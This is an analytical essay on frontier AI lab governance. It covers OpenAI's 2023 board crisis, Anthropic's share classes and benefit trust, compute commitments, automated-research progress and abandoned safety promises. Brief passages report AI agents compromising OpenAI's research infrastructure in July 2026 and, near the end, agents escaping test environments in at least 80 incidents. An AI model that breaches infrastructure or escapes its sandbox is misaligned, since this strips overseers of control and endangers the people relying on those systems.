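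Three departures had reduced OpenAI's board to six people by November 2023: employees Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before everyone else.

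On Saturday, investors pressed for Altman's return. The board had made Mira Murati interim chief executive, but she wanted him back too, and on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday OpenAI's staff threatened in an open letter to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in removing Altman. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo.

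The directors still had the legal right to keep Altman out, but doing so would have left them governing a company with hardly any staff. Rajan and Zingales's watchmaker had the better technique when her assistants left, but OpenAI's board would have had no similar advantage over its departing team. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and ran the data centres they depended on, so the team could have resumed work there without stealing a method or raising any money.

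The letter is a poor measure of how much the staff trusted Altman. Employees were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the sale was in doubt without him. Some people probably also signed because nearly everyone around them had.

### What came out in court

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI reported the firm's conclusion that the previous directors had lost trust in Altman, that they had not acted out of concern about product safety, and that his conduct had not required them to dismiss him. Altman then rejoined the board.

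Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission later revealed more about Altman's removal. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until the board was less friendly to Altman. Much of the evidence had come from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he had treated some second-hand claims as knowledge. He also said the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. On the weekend of the removal, the directors had discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge.

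*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, but it was deciding his claims, so the verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. Still, the testimony makes the board's defeat look less inevitable. If the four directors had prepared a successor, warned Microsoft and published their reasons, they might have kept more of the staff, though the share sale would still have counted against them.

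### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, it decided to keep the non-profit in control. It completed the restructuring in October.

The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its rights to profits above the caps for a stake of about 26% in the company. That stake has since shrunk, but the foundation appoints all of the company's directors regardless of how many shares it owns. Its safety and security committee can veto decisions related to safety. On those decisions, the company's directors have agreed to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

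Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doubts that much has changed. He pointed out to Gioino that nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board. In most disputes, the foundation's directors would therefore be overruling themselves. He also said that Altman had picked the current board, which slightly overstates Altman's role, because D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat in the settlement.

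OpenAI has removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Fried thought this mattered little, because the attorneys general still require the foundation to concentrate on safety. He was more concerned that OpenAI would ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement if the structure made its shares hard to sell. They could refuse, because public officials have the power to enforce OpenAI's mission, unlike Anthropic's.

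### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Anthropic offered them at $83 and they opened at $111.50, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* put the sum raised at a record $81.3 billion. The voting arrangements below come from the October filing and also appear in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began.

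| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
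| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together they hold a little under a tenth of the company, and giving away the 80% they have pledged would leave them with about 2%. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that with ordinary votes alone, they would have had only a limited voice once the company had public shareholders. The Class F share keeps its 50.1% no matter how many shares the founders give away or the company issues.

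A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote that share, so four people can control the result of a general vote. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. This is one of the few situations in which public shareholders could decide something important. The share disappears once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

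KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic will then divide its directors into three groups that serve three-year terms. If one group comes up for election each year, a hostile buyer would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the board, and even then could not replace the directors the trust elects.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Four trustees were serving in late October: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described the trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety. The trustees' power lies mainly in choosing directors, since they do not manage the company or set its strategy.

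*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the trust's original design. Under that design, Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors for one-year terms after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The trustees can demand information from the company, though it may withhold some of it, and they receive advance notice of certain major decisions. The company can sue to enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The lawyers mention no similar right for the public.

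The trust's majority on the board has been fragile. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, noted that its appointees first became a majority on 14 April 2026. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). This left three directors from the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive normally breaks ties. The trust therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to for at least those five months.

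### If the trust's directors wanted a new chief executive

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the board chooses and oversees the chief executive. Suppose all seven seats are filled and the four directors elected by the trust want to dismiss the current chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some board decisions need more than a simple majority, but if this one does not, they can dismiss him by four votes to three. If one of their seats is empty, the vote could tie at three each. Amodei could not break the tie because he would have a conflict of interest, but a tied motion would normally fail anyway. The trustees should therefore fill the empty seat first.

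The other founders could not reverse the dismissal with their 50.1% of the votes, because those votes elect only the directors the trust does not choose. They could, however, keep Amodei on the board as an ordinary director, alongside the people who had dismissed him.

Amodei's best formal appeal against dismissal would be to the trustees, who elected the four directors and can remove them. If he persuaded the trustees that the directors had acted badly, the trustees could appoint replacements who would reinstate him. If the trustees had encouraged the dismissal, his supporters would have to change the trust itself.

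Under the 2023 design, Anthropic's trustees and shareholders could agree to change the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees and directors could also do so until the trust gained its majority on the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could act without the trustees, and the required majority would rise over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders might therefore be able to overrule or abolish the trust whenever it did something they disliked. The charter in force in early October contained no such override. As loops observed, any mechanism for dismantling the trust had to be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

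The listing seems to have moved the power to overrule the trust from investors to insiders. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees overrule it together. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the employees' Class E shares as carrying votes on specified protections, which fits his reading. Public shareholders, with at most 49.9% of general votes, could not overrule the trust alone.

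If Mowshowitz is right, the dispute would depend on the staff, who could vote at Anthropic but had no formal vote at OpenAI and had to threaten to resign. A staff vote might make a crisis less destructive, since employees could defend their chief executive without wrecking the company. But it also weakens the trust when its independence would matter most, which is when a chief executive is popular with the staff but the trustees no longer consider that person safe.

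The founders might not all take his side either. If four of the seven agreed with the trustees, they would control the Class F share, and the staff could not replace the trust without them.

### DeepMind asks for independence

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to keep the technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more independence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had asked for a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders told staff about a plan to separate from Google. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's managers told employees in April 2021.

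Google had little reason to agree. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. An independent DeepMind would have needed someone to keep paying for its researchers and computing power, while Google would have given up control of work it had already paid for.

The founders had sold their shares, so they had no votes to bargain with. They could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's staff did two years later, but in 2021 few companies were ready to supply an entire research lab with chips at short notice.

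After that, Google integrated DeepMind more closely, and the lab had no independent board that could have objected when its head changed in August 2026. The ban on military use did not last either, as Google's agreement with the Pentagon shows. Both outcomes support putting such promises in a charter before a sale, while the founders can still refuse to sign.

### Do the rules hold in a crisis?

Anthropic's lawyers argued that AI companies need unusual restraints because the law does not yet constrain them as it does other powerful industries. They also reported that the founders believe safety and commercial success go together. The lawyers helped design the trust, so they had reason to favor it, but they called it a modest experiment and did not claim it would work.

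Some outside evidence supports protecting managers from impatient shareholders. Manso's theory and Bernstein's study of listings both suggest that managers who are easy to dismiss take fewer risks. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can usually insist on extra votes only when investors are very eager to buy, so the companies with multiple share classes were probably more promising to begin with.

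These studies are about protecting managers, whereas a trust exists partly to restrain them. Anthropic's Class F share helps the company pursue long-term aims only while the founders still have those aims. The trust is meant for when the founders no longer have them or have left the company.

Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter think such bodies can do the opposite of what they intend. They point to Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever let independent directors protect the brand's social mission, and in 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of its Israeli seller. Several American states sold their holdings in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the seller permanent rights, and it later spun off its ice cream business. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors tried to remove Altman, but most of them lost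 their seats as a result and he stayed in charge.

Gioino, who reported their argument, also notes that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion of market value in the months after the boycott. The dispute cannot explain the whole loss, because the shares also fell sharply in January 2022 after investors disliked Unilever's bid for GSK's consumer health business. The pattern also rests on few cases, since Fried and Reiter count only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic as having tried the arrangement. Still, Sutskever and Murati were both at OpenAI when its version failed, and neither adopted it in the companies they founded.

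Fried thought Anthropic's version was better because investors could end the trust. He expected that trustees who knew this would push the company somewhat but back down before a fight. After the listing, the trustees may have to worry about the founders and staff instead. This would probably have a similar effect, but the trustees would now be most cautious about opposing the people they are supposed to check.

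OpenAI's crisis is strong evidence that a board cannot dismiss a popular chief executive when staff are united in opposition and have somewhere else to go. It is weaker evidence about less dramatic uses of power. Employees would have much less reason to walk out together if a board delayed a release by two months, or chose the next chief executive after an ordinary retirement. Staff may also be divided, as they now are at OpenAI and Anthropic over the safety of the strongest internal models, and some might welcome the board's intervention.

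If trustees exercise this quieter influence, outsiders will rarely see it, so a lack of public conflict could mean the trust is either effective or idle. The empty seat is one of the few visible clues, because trustees who expected to need their majority would have had good reason to fill it quickly. But finding a qualified director with no ties to a competitor may have taken a long time.

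## Multi-year plans and how they have turned out

Outsiders rarely see trustees or directors at work, but they can compare a lab's published plans with what it did afterwards. Frontier labs have set research goals with target dates, signed decades-long contracts for computing power, and made promises about safety.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might "totally fail". Ten months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had met the first goal. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

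By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running AI agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for fewer hours than the researchers worked. Agents were particularly good at fixing problems with the company's research software, and one support team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers. But running time measures only effort, so an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach still adds to the total.

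Success rates are more informative. OpenAI published new ones in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, and EconoTimes reports the main figures in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | Agents finished without help, March 2026 | Agents finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
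| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures support OpenAI's announcement only because its definition allows for human direction. Even in October, agents could not finish about two thirds of the longer tasks by themselves. In the six months before the September announcement, more than half of the successful ones needed at least one human intervention. Human interns need supervision too, so the definition is defensible. But OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged whether it had been met, and an outside evaluator might have been stricter.

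OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will give them more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the agents are no better. But those who come to trust agents may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

### An automated researcher by March 2028

In March 2026 agents finished about 13% of the longer tasks alone, and in October about 35%. If the ratio of finished to unfinished tasks kept growing at the same pace, they would finish about 92% alone by March 2028. That would be impressive, but a research project lasts for months, and choosing a good one is a different skill from finishing a day's work.

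There is some evidence that automation is already speeding up research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the change.

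OpenAI's data are less dramatic. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, points out that the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off by autumn, although code per person had risen about eightfold. Writing code therefore probably no longer limits OpenAI's research. The company expects computing power and the tasks hardest to automate to matter more as agents take over other tasks.

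In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with the labs' internal data on the length of task agents can finish with 80% reliability. Forecasts based on METR's tests gave lengths 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Tests usually have clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, whereas much of the work inside a lab has neither. The internal figures are the better guide to whether a lab can manage without its staff. They are a weaker guide to the speed of progress, because a lab could improve its models twice as fast even with agents that constantly need help.

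Google DeepMind's account has shifted. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By late November, The News International reported that Kavukcuoglu was crediting self-improvement. Both accounts could be true if automation is offsetting increasingly hard research problems, or if it began to help only with the latest models. However, the head of a lab has a reason to emphasise its momentum, so the October figures deserve more weight.

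OpenAI might also miss its 2028 date deliberately. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped AI companies would slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. He published this the same weekend OpenAI said it had its intern. The company admits it does not yet know how to automate AI research completely and safely.

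### Will labs need fewer scarce people?

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would sacrifice to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If the researchers are right, six people with agents do as much as ten without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The answers also suggest that losing 30% of a team's computing power would hurt about as much as losing 40% of its staff. But the question was hypothetical, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

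Agents replace some kinds of work more than others. From August to mid-October they succeeded without help in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems, but in only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what they produced. People at OpenAI still choose research priorities and decide which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

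Suppose a researcher spends 60% of the week on work that agents can take over and 40% on deciding what to try and judging the results. If agents did all of that 60% without taking any of the researcher's time, the researcher could get through at most 2.5 times as much. A lab could then do the same research with fewer of these scarce people, but it would depend more on each of them, because each departure would take away up to 2.5 times as much of its output.

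It could also make leaving easier. In Rajan and Zingales's example, a lone assistant could not compete with the watchmaker, but a researcher who can rent capable agents needs fewer colleagues to start a competitor, though they will still need chips. But more of a lab's know-how may now be in the code and written records that agents produce, which stay with the lab when people leave.

### Anthropic's $900 billion

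Labs order those chips years in advance. In filings before its stock-market listing, Anthropic reported several very different totals for its purchase commitments, and the totals are easy to confuse.

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) counted leases that Anthropic had signed by 30 June but that had not yet started. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported a larger sum for leases in October. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) added up the minimum that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* and *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (both EconoTimes, 2026) gave totals for all purchases and leases.

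| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum owed to Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion), even if Anthropic does not use the capacity |
| $321.4 billion | Leases signed by 30 June 2026 but not yet started |
| $417 billion | Future leases for computing and infrastructure, in the October filing |
| About $895 billion | All purchase and lease commitments, in an early November filing |
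| $900.9 billion | The same, in the filing of 10 November |

These amounts overlap, so adding them would count some contracts twice. The two lease figures probably differ because Anthropic signed more leases after June. Most of the gap between $417 billion and $895 billion must come from non-lease purchases and any contracts signed between the two filings.

Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Its commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. But if it earned $68 billion in the first year and doubled its revenue every year after that, it would have earned a total of $476 billion after three years and $1,020 billion after four, passing the commitments in the fourth year. Doubling every year would be a marked slowdown. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 45% in the third quarter alone, according to Mowshowitz,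 and at that pace it would more than quadruple in a year.

Neither comparison takes account of when the payments fall due. About half of the money is for the years after 2030:

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | About $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

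(The second row assumes that the $451.6 billion Anthropic expects before the end of 2030 includes the first year's payments.)

The hardest period therefore begins in late 2027. The commitments average about $106 billion a year through the end of 2030, so Anthropic's revenue has to average more than one and a half times its present rate to cover them, before it pays any staff. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, the shortfall by the end of 2030 would be about $163 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the listing and raised $81 billion from it, so it could survive that for a while, but these contracts alone would use about three quarters of its cash.

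According to Global Data Center Hub, a few of Anthropic's electricity agreements run for 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases. These agreements last much longer than the equipment, so the company has promised to buy power for chips that nobody has designed yet.

### Buying too much or too little

Unlike Bell Labs, which had a secure income and could decide how to spend it, Anthropic has committed to spending money it still has to earn. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

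At a *New York Times* conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei called the range of revenue that Anthropic might earn a "cone of uncertainty", because the company has to arrange computing power years before it knows how much people will pay for the results. It may have to turn customers away to competitors if it buys too little, and may not earn enough to pay for the computing power if it buys too much. He said Anthropic therefore plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Even if those forecasts are accurate, that leaves roughly a one in ten chance of slower growth.

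In November 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That total is about 28 times OpenAI's 2026 revenue. Altman considered the risk of having too little computing power "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much". He added that if OpenAI got it wrong and could not recover, it should be allowed to fail.

So far, shortages of computing capacity have been more common than surpluses, both at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which rents chips from a competitor. But all of this evidence comes from a boom. Buying too little loses a lab some customers and perhaps a year of progress, while buying far too much may bankrupt it, so a long run of shortages does not prove that labs were too cautious.

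OpenAI's plans have also been less fixed than the announcements suggested. In February 2026 it told investors that it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, according to CNBC. Spending $1.4 trillion evenly over eight years would have meant about $875 billion by then, though the two figures do not necessarily conflict, because spending could rise steeply later. A clearer change came the same month, when the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia would invest $30 billion in OpenAI to replace a $100 billion arrangement the companies had announced in September 2025. That arrangement was only a letter of intent, so either company could withdraw.

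Even with firm contracts, getting the capacity on time depends on the supplier. Sean notes that Anthropic pays the three cloud companies only as they deliver the capacity. A late data centre would save Anthropic money for a time but leave it short of chips.

These contracts commit a lab to a quantity of computing power but let it change how it uses the chips. They also make idle chips expensive, so a lab that stops one kind of research has a strong incentive to start another.

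### OpenAI's promise to its safety team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jan Leike, led it. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received its promised share of computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

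OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. This has some merit, because people who train models every day may be more likely to use safety methods developed in their own groups. But it doesn't explain why the team had been short of chips while it existed. Altman conceded that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and *Fortune*'s sources said the company had never made clear how it would spread the 20% over four years. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while devoting a shrinking share of its computing power to the work. If its capacity had tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been about 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three.

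### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could develop adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it withdrew this and other unilateral commitments to pause. The new policy relied more on published safety goals and regular risk reports, and separately listed the measures Anthropic thought the whole industry should take.

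Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who oversaw the policy, told *Time* that such commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped and others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It said stopping would also make it harder for a lab to study the most advanced models or influence the rules for them, and that some of the strictest safeguards would be very hard for any one lab to achieve without government help.

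Critics replied that the competition was no surprise, because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and that a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing hurts the company. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision.

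Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one lab would do little to slow the others. But every lab can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it expects to lose to competitors unless it succeeds in automating AI research. Anthropic's later assurance that it might hold back anyway leaves the decision to its managers at the time, whereas the 2023 policy was meant to settle it in advance.

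OpenAI showed in summer 2026 that one lab can pause on its own, at least briefly. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used for training. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, it further restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

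In the following week, Astra-class work used 59.2% less computing power, but work on other models used 17.2% more, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the comparison, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restrictions held back one model without leaving many chips idle. OpenAI has not tried pausing all the large models at once, which would be much more expensive.

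### Contracts, dates and people

| Plan | Binding contract? | Deadline | Did the people in charge stay? | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | No | September 2026 | Yes | OpenAI says it succeeded |
| Anthropic's computing purchases | Yes | Various, to 2045 | Yes | In force, mostly not yet due |
| Nvidia's $100 billion for OpenAI | No | None fixed | Yes | Replaced by a smaller investment |
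| OpenAI's computing power for safety | No | July 2027 | No | Abandoned after 10 months |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | No | None | Yes | Withdrawn after 29 months |

OpenAI's deadline did not protect its safety team, but it made the failure easy to see. Anthropic's promise had no date and depended on the company's own judgement about danger, so nobody could identify a day on which the company had broken it. All seven of Anthropic's founders were still there when it dropped the promise, and one of them defended the decision, so keeping the same people in charge was not enough to protect the promise either. Sutskever and Leike's departure probably ended OpenAI's safety team, but the shortage of chips came first and may have been one reason Leike left.

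A contract looks more useful, because it gives someone outside the lab a reason and a legal right to object if the lab breaks it. Google and Amazon, for example, will notice if Anthropic does not pay. But a contract is less binding if it is easy to leave, and either side will soon be able to end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX at short notice. Most of the other payments are years away, so these contracts have not yet been tested in a bad year.

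Commercial interest explains the results at least as well. Automated research and more chips help a lab compete, while reserving chips for a safety team or stopping a training run can put it behind. OpenAI would have had good reason to build its intern even if it had never announced a date. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of a contract from the effect of wanting the result anyway.

A safety promise that outsiders could enforce would be a better test. The closest example is OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which is only about a year old. California's attorney general has since shown he is willing to confront the company. EconoTimes reported that he sued it in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments, and that he asked a court to order new safeguards.
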